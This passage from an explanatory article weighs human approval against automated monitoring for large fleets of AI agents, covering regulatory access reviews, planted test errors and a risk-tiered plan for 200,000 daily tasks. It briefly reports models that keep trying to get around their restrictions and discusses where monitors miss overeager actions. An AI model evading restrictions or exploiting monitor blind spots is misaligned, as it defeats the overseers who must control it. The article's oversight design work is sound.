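Fleet-wide monitoring can work better than approval of individual actions when damage builds up slowly. If every support agent refunds two euros too much, an approver may accept each refund, but the weekly refund total for the agents' template would show the problem.

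### Rules that require a person or a periodic review

A regulator or a contract may also require a company to keep some reviews. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to review the access of user accounts at least every six months. For application and system accounts, which would probably include most agents, the company sets the interval from its own risk analysis. In both cases management has to confirm that the access is still appropriate. The standard also requires automated review of audit logs, but this doesn't replace the access review, even when the logs show no problems.

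New York's Department of Financial Services similarly requires the companies it regulates to review all user access privileges at least once a year. Each company's highest-ranking executive and head of information security must also sign an annual statement about its compliance. Once its postponed rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

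Under these rules, a company can use software to prepare the review, but a person must be responsible for the result and can't pass that responsibility to a model. One person can understand a template well enough to own it, but nobody can meaningfully own a hundred copies that each run for ten minutes. The shop would still have to persuade its auditor that reviewing 400 entitlements on templates counts as reviewing 40,000 on instances, and the nightly comparison would be its main evidence.

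A required review can also turn into a formality. The signature looks the same whether a manager certifies 400 entitlements in five minutes or spends a week on them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends planted errors for approvals, and they would work here too. If the organization adds three entitlements that a template plainly doesn't need and the manager certifies all three, it learns that the manager isn't reviewing them carefully.

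### Replace, keep or divide

People who want to replace human review argue that any replacement should be compared with what reviewers actually do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck. Users who tire of it often turn the checks off, and a model that misses 17% of overeager actions is much safer than no check. The experiment with paid testers supports this argument for routine prompts, but not for replacing a specialist who reviews three important changes a day.

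There are also good reasons to keep people involved. If one model checks all 4,000 agents, its blind spots affect all of them, whereas 20 human approvers are less likely to all make the same mistake. People who never review anything may also lose the skill, which is why *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular practice without AI. Monitoring also doesn't change what an agent is trying to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and describing the problem, but rejected monitoring as a lasting solution for models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. OpenAI partly agrees, since its overview of Astra calls alignment the primary way to prevent misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

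This last argument is a case for better models more than for human approvers, who would also have trouble stopping such a model. The argument about shared blind spots is stronger, but a company can partly address it by using several different models as monitors, as OpenAI does.

Most companies that publish their methods divide the work by risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how large agent platforms now let people do more than approve or reject actions. People can also review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent partway through, and the platforms flag actions that can't be undone. Users seem to move in this direction on their own. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval. According to the Singapore Consensus, experienced users use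 automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

The example fleet could divide its 200,000 daily tasks like this:

| Tasks per day | Before the agent acts | Afterwards | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 that only read records or draft replies | Software checks permissions | A model reads every transcript, and people read a random 300 a month | 25 hours a month |
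| 19,800 that make changes the shop can undo | A model also checks each change | A model reads every transcript | Included in alerts |
| 200 that do something the shop can't undo | A named person also approves the action | A person reads the transcript | 10 minutes each, or 33 hours a day |
| Alerts from all tasks | – | People investigate up to ten a day | 30 minutes each, or 5 hours a day |

This would take about five people a day, plus the quarterly review of templates. If four of them shared the 200 approvals, each would see 50. Anthropic's testers did worst after about that many, so the shop should spread the requests out or rotate the staff. It could also plant five bad proposals a day, giving it 150 a month to measure how well the approvers are doing.

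The shop has to put each action in the right group before the agent takes it. The gateway should do this using the tool and its arguments rather than the agent's description of its task, because a task that begins as a question about a parcel may end with a deleted record. The gateway can also count changes. One changed address is easy to undo, but if an agent wrongly changes 50,000 overnight, the shop may not be able to reverse them before the morning's deliveries leave.
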